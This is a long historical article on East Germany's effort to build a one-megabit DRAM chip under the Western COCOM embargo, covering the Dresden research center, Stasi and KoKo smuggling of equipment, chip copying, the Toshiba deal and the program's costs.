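# East Germany's one-megabit chip: catching up in semiconductors under an embargo

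## The Western embargo and East Germany's chip program, 1949–1985

The U61000 was a memory chip that stored about a million bits of data. Engineers in Dresden developed it in the 1980s for the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in eastern Germany from 1949 to 1990. Erich Honecker, who led the country and its ruling party, the SED, received a specimen in September 1988, when Japanese companies had been mass-producing chips of that capacity for about two years. The GDR had about 16 million people and a planned economy in which the state owned nearly all of industry. It was trying to build a chip industry while the United States and its allies refused to sell it the necessary machines. The effort began in 1961, slowed badly in the early 1970s, resumed in 1977 and ended when the GDR did.

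### Memory chips and what they cost

The U61000 was a DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the type of chip that serves as the working memory of most computers. A DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell with one capacitor and one transistor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the computer has to keep reading and rewriting every cell, which is why the memory is called dynamic. The cells are all alike, and progress consists mostly of shrinking them to fit more on a chip. Manufacturers quadrupled the capacity roughly every three years, from 16 kilobits in the later 1970s to 64 kilobits around 1980, then 256 kilobits, and then one megabit in the mid-1980s. Each step needed finer patterns on the silicon, and therefore new optical equipment, purer materials and cleaner rooms.

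Factories make chips by the hundred on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced pattern can ruin a chip, and the share that works at the end is the yield. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether the yield is good or bad, so roughly:

cost of a working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs $240 to process and carries 200 chips. At a yield of 80 percent, each working chip costs $1.50, but at 10 percent it costs $12. Yields start low in every new generation of chips and rise as engineers find the faults, which they do faster when they run more wafers. Large output also spreads the cost of the factory and the design over more chips.

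One company's 256-kilobit chip does much the same job as another's, so buyers choose by price, and the first company to reach high volume can cut its price. In the mid-1980s Japanese firms took 90 percent of the American market for 256-kilobit chips and pushed the price from $25 to $2, according to Roesler, Barkleit and colleagues (1997), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. At $2, the factory with the 10 percent yield would lose $10 on every chip it sold. A country that arrived a few years late could therefore lose money on a chip that worked.

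### The embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, was set up in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and, from the early 1950s, Japan. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. The members kept three common lists of goods that they would not freely sell to communist states: one for nuclear items, one for weapons, and an industrial list for "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications, including computers and chip-making equipment.

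All COCOM members had to agree before an item went onto a list. A government that wanted to license a sensitive sale as an exception needed the consent of the others, so a single member could block it. COCOM itself issued no licenses and punished nobody. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them on its own exporters as strictly as it chose. Neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland were not members.

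West Germany was the member that mattered most to the GDR, and it had reasons to be less strict than Washington wished. Bonn did not regard the GDR as an ordinary foreign country and treated trade with it as a kind of domestic commerce. Trade was also one of Bonn's few ways to maintain ties with East Germans. The CIA's *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic* (1985) explained the flow of controlled technology by the common border and this special relationship. The analysts thought small items crossed so easily that they were surprised not to detect more cases. They conceded that American intelligence on East German technology was thin, so their account is an informed judgment. The Carter and Reagan administrations both tightened the controls, most noticeably after 1980, and in 1982 Washington quarreled openly with Bonn and other European capitals over equipment for a Soviet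 gas pipeline.

### Dresden, 1961–1974

The GDR began work on integrated circuits (several components on one piece of silicon) early. In March 1961, as the American company Fairchild was bringing the first ones to market, East German officials asked the physicist Werner Hartmann whether he would lead research on them. Hartmann had worked on semiconductors before 1945 and then spent ten years in the Soviet Union, at an institute that contributed to the atomic bomb. His research center opened in Dresden on August 1, 1961.

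The center developed slowly. Augustine (2003), in *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR*, describes how Hartmann, its director, spent years begging for buildings, money and instruments. Between 1961 and 1963, at least thirteen senior officials were responsible for the center at various times. It had 210 employees at the end of 1964, and work on integrated circuits proper began only in 1966. Much of this account rests on memoirs that Hartmann wrote in the 1980s to explain his own downfall. But an internal state report from 1963 contains the same complaint, that the center had grown more or less by itself, without systematic support from above.

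Some officials doubted that the effort was worthwhile. Robert Rompe, a physicist on the party's Central Committee, argued in 1965 that a country building medium-sized computers for its own use would hardly recover the development costs. The minister for science, Herbert Weiz, asked whether microelectronics would become a second aircraft industry, referring to the prestige project that the GDR had abandoned in 1961, when it employed 25,000 people. These doubts were sensible and close to the central problem, because the price of a chip falls as production volume rises.

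Others hoped for a cheaper route through thin-film technology, in which engineers deposit wiring and resistors on a plate of glass or ceramic and attach the transistors separately. Planners expected it to supply industry faster than silicon circuits would, and researchers hoped eventually to deposit the transistors as well. Deposited transistors never worked reliably, and the Dresden center gave up its part of the program at the end of the 1960s. Hartmann had also believed in the technology as a backup, though it never took more than a tenth of the center's research capacity.

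Roesler and colleagues report that output in electrical engineering and electronics grew by almost 60 percent in the second half of the 1960s, faster than in any other branch of East German industry. But the branch also made televisions and motors, so its growth is weak evidence of progress in chips. Semiconductors' share of the value of electronic components is a better indicator. *Constructing Socialism* (Stokes 2000) puts that share at about 19 percent in the GDR in 1970, compared with nearly a third in the United States and Britain as early as 1965.

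In December 1970 the Central Committee decided to cut electronics investment sharply. In May 1971 Honecker replaced Walter Ulbricht, who had staked a good deal on advanced technology, and in June the party congress confirmed the cuts. Honecker wanted housing and consumer goods, along with a larger base of energy and raw materials. By 1974 investment in electrical engineering and electronics had fallen to 68.4 percent of its 1970 level. During these years the microprocessor appeared in the West, and memory chips became a mass product there.

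The cuts did real damage, but the program was already behind, and work continued. In November 1973 the Dresden center finished a laboratory version of a Texas Instruments calculator chip, with about 4,000 transistors on 30 square millimeters, and a factory in Erfurt began making it the next year. In June 1974 Hartmann's superior summoned him to Berlin, dismissed him without warning and barred him from the building. The Stasi, the GDR's security ministry, had by then filled nearly 49 binders with material on him, and wrongly blamed him for the center's troubles. Eight years later Hartmann noted bitterly that cheap pocket calculators were still unavailable in the GDR.

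### The decision of 1977

The leadership changed its mind largely because of exports. Machine tools were among the products that earned the GDR hard currency, the Western money it needed for imports and for servicing the growing debts from Honecker's social policy. From the early 1970s, Western manufacturers were fitting their machine tools with computerized controls. Stokes writes that the GDR ignored this development. By the middle of the decade, it risked offering well-engineered machines with obsolete electronics. A public debate about microelectronics in West Germany helped persuade the SED that the problem was serious.

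In June 1977 the Central Committee resolved to speed up the development, production and use of microelectronics. It had commissioned a comparison with the world's leaders, which Roesler and colleagues cite from a 1989 dissertation at the party's own academy:

| Field | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Analog circuits | 4–8 years |
| Digital memory chips and microprocessors | 6–7 years |
| Special production equipment | up to 9 years |

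The equipment was between a tenth and a third as productive as the international standard, and costs were five to ten times as high. The CIA later mentioned a gap of 20 years, but that estimate covered technology in general and came without an explanation of its basis. The party's own figures are more specific and easier to believe. They also show that the GDR was further behind in the machines that make chips than in the chips themselves, and poor machines mean poor yields, whatever the quality of the design.

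The program had some success in its original purpose. By 1985 the CIA was reporting that the GDR had been building computerized controls for machine tools since 1982, and that the tools compared favorably with Western ones, though the software lagged behind. Such controls do not require the newest generation of memory, so machine tools alone could not justify pursuing it.

### Who did what

The government reorganized the industry around combines (*Kombinate*), groups of state-owned factories and research centers under one management. The Mikroelektronik combine, founded on January 1, 1978, was based in Erfurt and was responsible for mass-producing chips. Its main plants were in Erfurt and in Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border. The Dresden center developed new generations of chips and the processes for manufacturing them, and the factories then had to get those processes working on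 their own lines. Carl Zeiss Jena, the old optical company, built production equipment.

The fourth organization, Robotron, was also based in Dresden. It was the GDR's only computer manufacturer, with about 65,000 employees, and a customer for chips. The megabit chip came from the research center, which the government transferred to Zeiss in July 1986, not from Robotron. Robotron never built enough up-to-date computers, so in the mid-1980s the SED had to let factories and institutes buy Western personal computers in second-hand shops that the state had set up for private citizens.

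These organizations had cooperated poorly in the past. In 1963 Hartmann proposed that Zeiss and his center work together on photolithography, the optical method of printing circuit patterns onto silicon. Zeiss's research director refused because the company's microscopes earned hard currency and he did not want to take people off them. Zeiss agreed in 1966. In 1970 it declined to supply Dresden with a microscope that the center urgently needed for measurements, because the whole year's production was going abroad. This was quite rational for Zeiss, because the plan rewarded immediate exports, while the benefits of a domestic chip industry would come later and go to others.

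### The whole chain at home

A chip factory depends on suppliers to purify and slice silicon, make the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and build the machines that expose, etch and test the wafers. Western and Japanese firms specialized in one or two of these tasks and sold to chipmakers across the West and Japan. The GDR tried to do nearly all of them itself. When the domestic supplier could not process silicon to the required purity, the Dresden center cut its own wafers. Hartmann claimed that by 1974 nearly all the equipment in the country's semiconductor plants, apart from a few English machines, had come from his center or from joint projects with it. Augustine quotes this claim from his memoirs, and he was not a neutral witness, but even allowing for exaggeration, it describes a research institute doing the work of a whole supply industry.

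This was impressive but very expensive. Each type of machine needed its own development team, whose costs were spread over a handful of units instead of hundreds. The burden also grew with each generation. According to Stokes, Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, took nine person-months to develop, while its 32-bit design from 1981 took a hundred person-years. That is more than a hundredfold increase in a decade, during which the GDR's population did not grow. Research spending in the country's electrical and electronics industry rose from about 1.6 billion East German marks in 1978 to around 2.3 billion in the early 1980s, then stayed at that level until 1985.

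Roesler and colleagues regard this refusal to take part in the international division of labor as the program's basic flaw, more serious than the shortage of hard currency or the difficulty of getting around the embargo. Their judgment seems right on the economics, but the refusal is hard to separate from the embargo, because self-sufficiency was partly a doctrine and partly a result of other countries not selling. In the 1960s Hartmann had asked to buy the plans for a pilot production line from the Soviet Union or the United States. The Soviet side had none to offer, and American rules forbade the sale.

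### What the allies supplied

As a small country, East Germany had good reason to share the work with the rest of the Soviet bloc, but Moscow considered microelectronics a military matter and did not want to share it. East German and Soviet ministers promised each other joint research on integrated circuits in 1965. When Hartmann visited Moscow the following year, the Soviet minister gave him some instruments for measuring dust but could not grant his request that East German specialists attend Soviet conferences. Two Soviet planners who came to Dresden to help design the pilot line knew nothing about the subject. From 1968 to 1970 the GDR tried without success to place its engineers as trainees in Soviet plants, and Ulbricht's proposal for a common electronics institute also failed. Because Hartmann had dealt with Soviet institutes, the authorities barred him from travelling to the West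 from mid-1966.

The GDR did somewhat better in computers. Under a program that began in 1969, the members of Comecon, the economic organization of the communist states, divided up the development of machines modeled on IBM's. The GDR benefited from its share of the work, but it also came to depend on its partners for some chips and for components such as Bulgarian disk drives, whose poor quality was a constant source of complaint. The CIA rated the GDR the most advanced country of the bloc in microelectronics, which meant that it had little to learn from its partners. In 1979 it supplied the Soviet Union with about a thousand small computers based on an Intel processor.

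A further agreement in October 1984 promised joint research in microelectronics and other fields until 2000. A secret East German review of May 1988, which Roesler and colleagues found in the Stasi's files, shows that little came of such promises. East German and Soviet research teams were not working together directly. Soviet deliveries were so late that they endangered the opening of a new chip factory in Erfurt, and when Soviet chips failed to arrive, the GDR had to buy replacements in the West. The Soviets complained too, because one of Zeiss's best machines had reached about a twentieth of the performance stated in its brochure.

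## Smuggling, espionage and secret deals with foreign firms, 1977–1988

Because Moscow supplied so little, the GDR looked for Western technology and acquired much of it covertly. East German buyers had smuggled components and machines since the 1960s, and after 1977 smuggling became a regular part of supplying the chip industry. It eventually covered almost everything needed to make an advanced chip, from crystal-growing furnaces and etching machines to light-sensitive lacquers, gases and ceramic packages.

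Much of what historians know about the trade comes through one buyer, Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer who became an export salesman and a Stasi informant. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin 2008) follows his career through the Stasi's files, and his memoir, *Deckname »Saale«* (Ronneberger 1999), named after his old code name, gives his own version. Both accounts call for some caution, because the files consist largely of reports that Ronneberger wrote for his superiors and the memoir leaves out awkward facts. In the memoir he says he signed up with the Stasi in May 1965 out of political conviction. But Zatlin found an indictment for reckless homicide in the file. In December 1965 Ronneberger had driven after drinking at lunch and killed a pedestrian in Berlin. On Zatlin's reading, he agreed to work for the Stasi shortly afterwards, and the charge disappeared.

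### The buyers and their suppliers

Two organizations did most of the buying. The science and technology section of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service obtained documents, samples and machines through agents and front companies. Kommerzielle Koordinierung, or KoKo, was a trading organization under Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, who was also a Stasi colonel. It earned hard currency outside the normal plan, so it could pay for imports when the ministries could not. Gerhard Schürer, who headed the State Planning Commission, later put KoKo's contribution at two to three billion marks a year. Ronneberger, who ran its import unit for microelectronics, estimates that KoKo spent almost DM 2 billion on equipment, components and computers for the program between 1986 and 1990, most of it on embargoed goods.

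Competition between the two organizations was expensive. Zatlin puts the premium on embargoed goods at 30 to 80 percent. According to Ronneberger, his own unit normally paid 30 to 40 percent extra, and the Stasi's buyers paid 50 to 80 percent or more. He had an interest in making his rivals look wasteful, but his explanation is plausible. The intelligence officers won credit with the leadership for what they delivered, and nobody asked about the cost. They also had contacts in the ministries and combines who told them early what industry would need, so they could sign a contract before his unit had heard of the project. In one case they arranged to buy a production line for floppy-disk drives through a West German middleman, although the line was not under embargo. Ronneberger believed he could have saved at least DM 1 million by going directly to the Japanese manufacturer.

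Many of the Western suppliers were small trading firms, and some needed this business to survive. Others had political reasons as well. One West German businessman, an influential member of the liberal Free Democrats, thought sharing technology helped overcome the division of Germany. In March 1985 he brought 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor to the East German town of Gera and received DM 60,000. Ronneberger's Soviet-built Lada broke down on the way back to Berlin with the goods in the trunk, and a stranger in a BMW with diplomatic plates towed him to a parking lot.

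The methods for smuggling small items were simple. An Austrian and his grandson left components in a locker at a West Berlin railroad station and took the key to Ronneberger's office in the East. Ronneberger got a computer system for design and manufacturing across the border by listing it under a false name in the middle of a very long freight list. To get an American laser-guided landing system, a West German partner bought an aircraft that had one and flew it to the GDR. Soviet specialists removed the system, and the aircraft went back to West Germany for resale.

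To smuggle large production machines, East Germany needed a credible buyer in a third country. A Munich firm obtained used ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It named Siemens in South Africa as the final user, but the implanters went to the research center in Dresden. Some manufacturers cooperated directly. By Ronneberger's account, the West German vacuum equipment maker Leybold agreed in 1988 to provide the complete documentation for one of its etching machines so that Zeiss could build it. The Stasi removed every trace of the papers' origin before Zeiss's engineers saw them.

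In 1984 a camper van carried smuggled silicon worth about DM 660,000 into East Germany. The driver stopped at a hotel in Erfurt to sleep, and about two hours later the van caught fire, destroying DM 250,000 worth of the load.

### The arrest of 1982

In early March 1982 Ronneberger took the train to Bavaria to negotiate over embargoed Japanese machines for making power transistors. West German authorities were expecting him and arrested him carrying a suspiciously large amount of cash. Two courts rejected the charge of espionage for lack of evidence, but prosecutors kept him in jail on a lesser charge connected with illegal exports. Zatlin found in the East German files that Ronneberger had in fact overseen more than DM 3 million in illegal imports from the firm he was visiting.

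According to Zatlin, the Bavarian authorities held him until October, though the Stasi's report on his return is dated August 30. The Stasi could not establish what he had told his interrogators. It gave him one of the country's highest decorations in a secret ceremony and continued to watch him. By August 1983 his case officer had drawn up a new plan for working with him, and he made his most important deals after that.

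### How to copy a chip

East German engineers called copying *Nacherfinden*, or re-inventing. They started with a sample chip, which was usually easy to obtain because chips are small and manufacturers sell them by the million. They dissolved the package and photographed the silicon under a microscope. Then they etched away the top layer, photographed the one beneath, and continued downward. They traced the transistors and connections in the photographs and drew a circuit diagram, which they could test against the behavior of a working chip.

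The engineers then had to adapt the layout to their equipment. If the machines could not print lines as fine as the original's or align the layers as accurately, the engineers had to widen the lines and move the components apart. The larger chip meant fewer chips per wafer and a lower yield, so even a copy that worked perfectly could cost much more than the original.

At around one megabit, copying a chip began to cost more than designing one. The lines on such a chip are about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, not much more than the wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary microscope no longer shows them clearly. Copyists needed electron microscopes and had to cut through the chip to see the structure of its cells. A bigger difficulty was that photographs show the shapes on a chip but very little of the process that produced them. Making a microprocessor takes about 250 steps, according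 to Ronneberger. Each has its own temperatures, times, gases or doses, and in a memory cell these matter as much as the shapes. A copyist with different machines has to find new settings for most of the steps and then redraw the cell to suit them. That is most of a designer's work, on top of the cost of deciphering the original.

Smuggling had meanwhile made chips easier to design. KoKo bought computers from the American company Digital Equipment. It also bought software for laying out circuits, including the source code, which Digital's ordinary customers did not receive. Ronneberger writes that without these tools, developing the one-megabit chip would have taken years longer or failed.

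Robotron also copied one of Digital's computers, the 32-bit VAX, and had the same problems on a larger scale. Ronneberger's unit supplied two of the machines and as many service manuals and wiring diagrams as it could find. Robotron's engineers took the machine apart and replaced each standard component with one from the GDR or its allies. The replacements had to match the originals even in details Digital had not published, such as behavior at different temperatures. A handful of chips were Digital's own and had no documentation, so the engineers had to work out what each one did and write a specification for it.

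The copy was supposed to free the GDR from embargoed parts, but the GDR again turned to Western manufacturers for its most important chips. While the engineers waited for domestic versions, Ronneberger bought more than a hundred of Digital's circuit boards through a small West German dealer, and the engineers unsoldered the chips they needed. He then used another West German firm as a front to order three types of chip from Ferranti in Britain, enough for three years' production, for about DM 3 million. Some 60 further types were to come from Siemens. In June 1988 a Robotron engineer posing as an employee of the front firm attended a Siemens seminar on designing them. West German police ended this arrangement in May 1989 by arresting the middleman.

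Digital knew of the East's interest in its technology. Engineers who examined one of its VAX processors under a microscope found a line of clumsy Russian etched into the chip. It meant roughly "when you care enough to steal the very best," a play on an American greeting-card slogan.

### Toshiba

Toshiba, a leading Japanese maker of memory chips, was willing to sell the GDR complete documentation for its chips, which should spare a copyist most of this work. The company first helped with the 64-kilobit chip. In 1987 the Erfurt factory had the full documentation for that chip but still had to reject a large share of its output.

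Following a set of instructions requires well-maintained machines, pure chemicals, very clean rooms and people who can recognize a fault. Zatlin mentions the GDR's trouble with clean rooms in particular, and with the supply bottlenecks of a planned economy. Rich companies had such problems too. Siemens licensed the one-megabit chip from Toshiba, and a former Siemens developer recalls in Kiel University's *Technical Disasters in Microelectronics* that the new factory in Regensburg still suffered a major disaster early in production. But Siemens could openly ask Toshiba and the equipment makers for help, while the GDR often could not admit that it owned the machine in question.

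In 1985 Ronneberger made a larger deal with Toshiba. For DM 25 million the company would supply the equipment and knowledge to manufacture 256-kilobit chips. Toshiba delivered with what Zatlin calls remarkable zeal. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The company feared that its East German deal, a second violation of the COCOM rules, would also come to light. After a meeting in Vienna in January 1988, an East German negotiator recorded Toshiba's offer to return 95 percent of the money if the GDR destroyed all evidence of the deal, including the chip designs.

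Ronneberger agreed. He broke the templates for the chip and bathed the pieces in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched. The templates he destroyed were copies he had made for the occasion, and the GDR kept the originals. If Toshiba paid the refund in full, the designs cost the GDR only DM 1.25 million.

Accounts differ on whether the GDR ever obtained a license for the 256-kilobit chip. Zatlin describes a sale of equipment and know-how but does not call it a license. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a license, since the GDR received much of what a licensee would, under a contract that neither side could acknowledge.

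It is also uncertain why Toshiba withdrew. One explanation is the semiconductor agreement of 1986, in which Japan promised the United States that it would stop selling chips below cost and open its own market. The agreement gave Japanese companies more reason to avoid offending Washington. Zatlin attributes the withdrawal to the scandal of 1987, which fits the dates better. He cites reports on talks with Toshiba about the 256-kilobit chip in Tokyo in July 1987 and in Leipzig that September, so the two sides were still negotiating a year after the agreement.

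The evidence is weakest for the staged destruction. Zatlin cites only one document from the time for it, a February 1988 letter from Ronneberger to Schalck and another official. The trick may well have happened as Ronneberger described it, but he had a strong motive to report a success.

The GDR was slow to use whatever it kept. In August 1989, four years after the deal, KoKo was still planning to import equipment for what it described as the start of mass production of 256-kilobit chips.

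### The machine that could not be smuggled

Making the one-megabit chip in large numbers required a stronger type of ion implanter, the high-current implanter, though the engineers could make samples without it. According to Ronneberger, the GDR needed more than 25 of these machines, at DM 6 to 9 million each. Neither KoKo nor the Stasi ever obtained one.

Only American and Japanese companies built these machines, and very few factories in the world were advanced enough to need them. Siemens was the only plausible customer in Europe, and even Taiwan, a favorite cover address, was no longer believable. The manufacturers investigated a buyer before making an offer, supervised the transport and later paid surprise visits to check that the machine was still there.

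In April 1988 a French supplier who had served Ronneberger well for years offered two implanters from the American market leader, Eaton, for $4.96 million. The Argentine military's purchasing agency would pose as the buyer. The aircraft carrying them was due in East Berlin on December 28, and Schalck had already announced the success to Günter Mittag, the Politburo member in charge of the economy. On December 27 an anonymous telex arrived with a warning, in broken German, that the machines would never come. The implanters were never delivered, but the supplier's partners cashed the letter of credit. Ronneberger recovered about DM 4 million by withholding payment for the Frenchman's other deliveries. A parallel attempt through an Israeli dealer and South Africa cost a further $2.15 million in advance payments.

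Another West German dealer had offered an Eaton implanter without being asked. The Stasi already distrusted him because he delivered difficult goods so easily, and the offer increased its suspicion that he was a Western agent. According to Zatlin, officers set traps for him for twelve months, found nothing, and took the lack of evidence as a further sign of guilt. They forbade Ronneberger to deal with him. Their suspicion may have been right, since a genuine offer of such a machine was very unlikely by then.

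### What espionage achieved

The GDR could have bought older types of chip ready-made. In July 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated with a South Korean manufacturer for about 50,000 64-kilobit chips. The South Koreans asked the equivalent of 2.70 to 3.20 East German marks per chip, while the Mikroelektronik combine charged 5.50 to 6.50, and they were willing to print the name of an East German manufacturer on the chips. The order would have saved less than 200,000 marks, and saving money was not its main purpose. Ronneberger's colleague blurted out to the South Koreans that the chips were needed to "save face before the Politburo," and Ronneberger reported him for the indiscretion. The surviving report concerns the talks, and it is not clear whether the chips were delivered.

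Markus Wolf, the longtime head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, claimed that its work had given the economy "a powerful stimulus." The historian Kristie Macrakis makes a narrower claim, that the GDR saved on research and development. The possible savings were certainly large. Ronneberger quotes an East Berlin market researcher's estimate, from 1990, of what a company had to spend on research and development for each generation of memory:

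| Generation | Research and development per company |
|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | DM 220 million |
| 256 kilobits | DM 510 million |
| 1 megabit | DM 750 million |

The DM 25 million for Toshiba was a bargain compared with these sums, even without the refund. But Macrakis did not think espionage could close the gap, and concluded that the Stasi's officers knew this.

Zatlin accepts that there were savings but considers them beside the point, because the premiums used up part of them and a factory had to master one generation of chips before it could produce the next, whatever documents it had. His best evidence is the 256-kilobit chip, which cost more than 566 East German marks to make. The state sold it to domestic factories for 17 marks, while similar chips in Western Europe cost DM 5 to 15, or 18 to 54 East German marks at the exchange rate the government used.

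He slightly overstates the case when he says that espionage did nothing to narrow the gap. Ronneberger, who was realistic about the result, puts the lag at the end of the 1980s at about five years for memory and longer for microprocessors. The party's 1977 comparison had put it at six to seven years. Both figures are rough, but they suggest a gain of a year or two in memory. Since each generation of chips needed more expensive machines than the last, the GDR would almost certainly have fallen further behind without smuggling.

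Zatlin has the better argument on the economics, though. Espionage could considerably reduce the cost of developing a chip, which a manufacturer pays once, but it did much less to reduce the cost of poor yields, which recurs with every wafer.

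## The one-megabit chip, 1986–1990

On February 11, 1986, the Politburo ordered the development of a one-megabit chip. East German factories were not yet mass-producing the 64-kilobit chip, two generations older, and the country had no working sample of the 256-kilobit chip in between. Engineers therefore had to develop the new chip without most of the practice they would usually get on earlier generations.

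Debt was one reason for the hurry. Roesler and colleagues report that Günter Mittag hoped microchips would save the GDR from insolvency. In *Kadersicherung im Kombinat VEB Carl Zeiss Jena*, a study of how the Stasi vetted staff at Zeiss, Buthmann (1997) thinks military aims mattered more. In May 1983 the Politburo had approved 42 military projects for Zeiss, the most ambitious of them an optical homing device for naval missiles. Military goods then made up 15.7 percent of the combine's output, and planners wanted about 28 percent by 1990. According to a Stasi report of July 1986, Honecker and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that Zeiss would carry out its high-technology program in full and that the program would also serve as cover for the military research. The two kinds of work clearly overlapped, but it does not follow that anyone wanted the memory chip mainly for weapons,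 since East German computers also needed memory.

On July 1, 1986, the government transferred the Dresden research center to Zeiss, which by that autumn had 24 plants and about 69,000 employees. The transfer made some sense because Zeiss built the machines that printed the circuits and had cooperated badly with Dresden for two decades. But the factories in Erfurt and Frankfurt an der Oder stayed in the Mikroelektronik combine, so the developers now worked for a different organization from the people who were supposed to mass-produce their chips. Gerhard Barkleit, a physicist who had worked at the center, reports in his microelectronics article in Roesler and colleagues that the transfer at first caused considerable difficulties and delayed important projects.

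The center also got a new boss, Wolfgang Biermann, who had run Zeiss since 1975, sat on the Central Committee and had Mittag's confidence. In 1976 Ronneberger, then in charge of Zeiss's foreign trade, told the Stasi that Biermann had introduced himself to his managers by saying he would put a noose around their necks and tighten it, then loosen it so that they learned to appreciate air. In September 1987 another informant, a senior employee, reported that people no longer voiced doubts about any decision because the punishments were so drastic. Informants often had grievances of their own, but Buthmann found the same complaints in many reports over more than a decade.

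### Design and equipment

The U61000 was organized as 1,024k × 1 bit, so it had 1,048,576 cells and delivered one bit at a time. A computer that handled eight bits at once needed eight of these chips, which together gave it a megabyte of memory. The chip measured 12.60 by 4.53 millimeters, or about 54 square micrometers per bit, including each bit's share of the control circuits. Its finest structures were about one micrometer wide. Reading a bit took 100 to 120 nanoseconds. The engineers used CMOS, which pairs two opposite types of transistor so that the circuits draw little current when idle.

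The chip went through three versions. The U61000-1 was for development, the U61000-2.1 followed improvements to the design and the process, and the U61000-2.2 was meant for production. The chips carried the Zeiss logo, which, according to CPU Shack's *East German CPU's*, apparently appeared on no other Dresden product.

Much of the equipment was East German. *Made in GDR* (Park 2019) lists electron-beam writers, which draw the circuit patterns, along with coating machines, ion-beam etchers and other lithographic equipment. Zeiss and the Dresden firm Elektromat developed and built these for the purpose. The computers, some other machines and the ceramic packages came from Western suppliers, including Heraeus in Hanau, West Germany, through third countries such as India and Vietnam. But Buthmann points out that equipment the GDR presented as its own was often bought abroad or imitated.

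It is harder to settle whether the design was Toshiba's. Park calls the story that it was copied a rumor. In Park's account, the planners wanted to follow Siemens, which had licensed Toshiba's chip, and the Stasi's foreign intelligence service obtained the documents. The engineers soon saw that the designs did not fit their machines and drew their own. Park offers no documents for this, but it is plausible, since anyone copying a chip on different equipment had to redo most of the work at this scale anyway. The rumor may also come partly from the 256-kilobit chip, whose design Toshiba did sell to the GDR.

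However, Dale mentions in *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three books on East German technology, that the GDR pursued the one-megabit chip on two incompatible tracks, one with the Soviet Union and one with a Japanese partner. Most likely, East Germans developed the layout and the process with Western design software and some knowledge of how Toshiba had solved the same problems.

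### The handover

Biermann presented the first working sample to Honecker on September 12, 1988, in the State Council building in East Berlin. A photograph in Marotz (2014, in *On the way to world class*) shows Bernd Junghans and Jens Knobloch explaining the circuit diagram to members of the Politburo. The diagram covered sheets of paper several meters long, and East Germans soon joked that the Politburo had seen the first computer chip one could walk around in.

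Honecker may not have received the original chip. According to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalog entry from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum in Paderborn, some employees swapped it for a similar one shortly beforehand, and one of them still has the original. The entry is the only evidence, and it is not very careful, since it wrongly names Erfurt as the place of manufacture. "Similar" could mean another U61000, in which case the employees just kept a souvenir. The story is no reason to doubt that Dresden had a working chip, because the center later made thousands.

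Honecker wanted to show the chip to Gorbachev as proof that the East German economy could do without Soviet-style reforms. Zatlin repeats another historian's anecdote in which Gorbachev asked when mass production would begin, and the embarrassed East Germans quickly led him away.

### Pilot production and the end

The Dresden center began pilot production in 1989. An internal party paper of September that year, which Buthmann reproduces, compared the GDR's progress with the leaders'. Its dates from 1990 onward were targets:

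| Generation | GDR: first sample | GDR: laboratory production | GDR: mass production | Abroad: mass production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | 1981 | 1986 | 1988 | 1979–80 |
| 256 kilobits | 1987 | 1988 | 1990 | 1983 |
| 1 megabit | 1988 | 1989 | 1992 | 1986–87 |
| 4 megabits | 1991 | 1993 | 1994–95 | 1989–90 |

The GDR would be five to six years behind other countries in mass-producing the one-megabit chip, provided that its factories met their target. In September 1988 the gap could seem to be only a year or two, but only if one compared the GDR's first sample with other countries' mass production. Of the four chips, its factories had by then mass-produced only the 64-kilobit chip, eight to nine years late.

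Roesler and colleagues cite an estimate of five to seven years for the overall lag at the end of the 1980s, from the same party dissertation as the 1977 comparison. The lag in memory was six to seven years in 1977, so the apparent gain is small. Even that gain is doubtful, because the timetable shows that most of the improvement was still to come.

Senior officials did not always get an honest account. In August 1989 the State Planning Commission reported that the one-megabit chip had gone into production. Someone, probably the responsible Stasi officer, put a red question mark next to the claim on one surviving copy of the report.

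Park puts the total output from 1988 to 1990 at about 35,000 chips, enough to give some 4,400 computers a megabyte of memory each. The plan for 1990 and 1991 was about 100,000 chips a year, which is about how many Toshiba made in a day. Even if the true total was twice Park's figure, the GDR's entire output was less than Toshiba's output for one day.

Full series production never began. Planning for a four-megabit chip had already started when the currency union with West Germany exposed East German industry to open competition in the summer of 1990. The GDR ceased to exist that October.

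### What the program cost

The usual figure for investment between 1977 and 1988 is 14 billion marks. These were almost certainly East German marks, although Zatlin gives the sum in West German marks. Barkleit took the figure from the party dissertation, and Buthmann found it in a party speech that attributed it to a meeting of the Central Committee. Both the dissertation and the speech are East German, and the GDR counted domestic investment in its own currency. At the government's rate of 3.6 to 1, the total was about DM 3.9 billion. Dale gives a figure of scores of billions of marks, which may include research and other spending, and adds that each major international chipmaker invested more.

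The only unit cost available for the U61000 is Marotz's rough estimate that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. The 256-kilobit chip is better documented. Zatlin puts its production cost at 566 marks, between 10 and 31 times the Western price. The state covered 97 percent of that, so customers paid 17 marks, slightly less than the cheapest Western chip would have cost at the official exchange rate. Zatlin writes that even the subsidized price compared poorly with the Western one, but his own conversion does not support this. The low price created a different problem, because it gave factory managers no reason to ask whether the country should be making the chip.

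Dale puts this chip's production run at half a million. If each chip cost 566 marks and sold for 17, the subsidy came to about 275 million marks. A commercial producer's normal run was at least 120 million chips, or 240 times as many.

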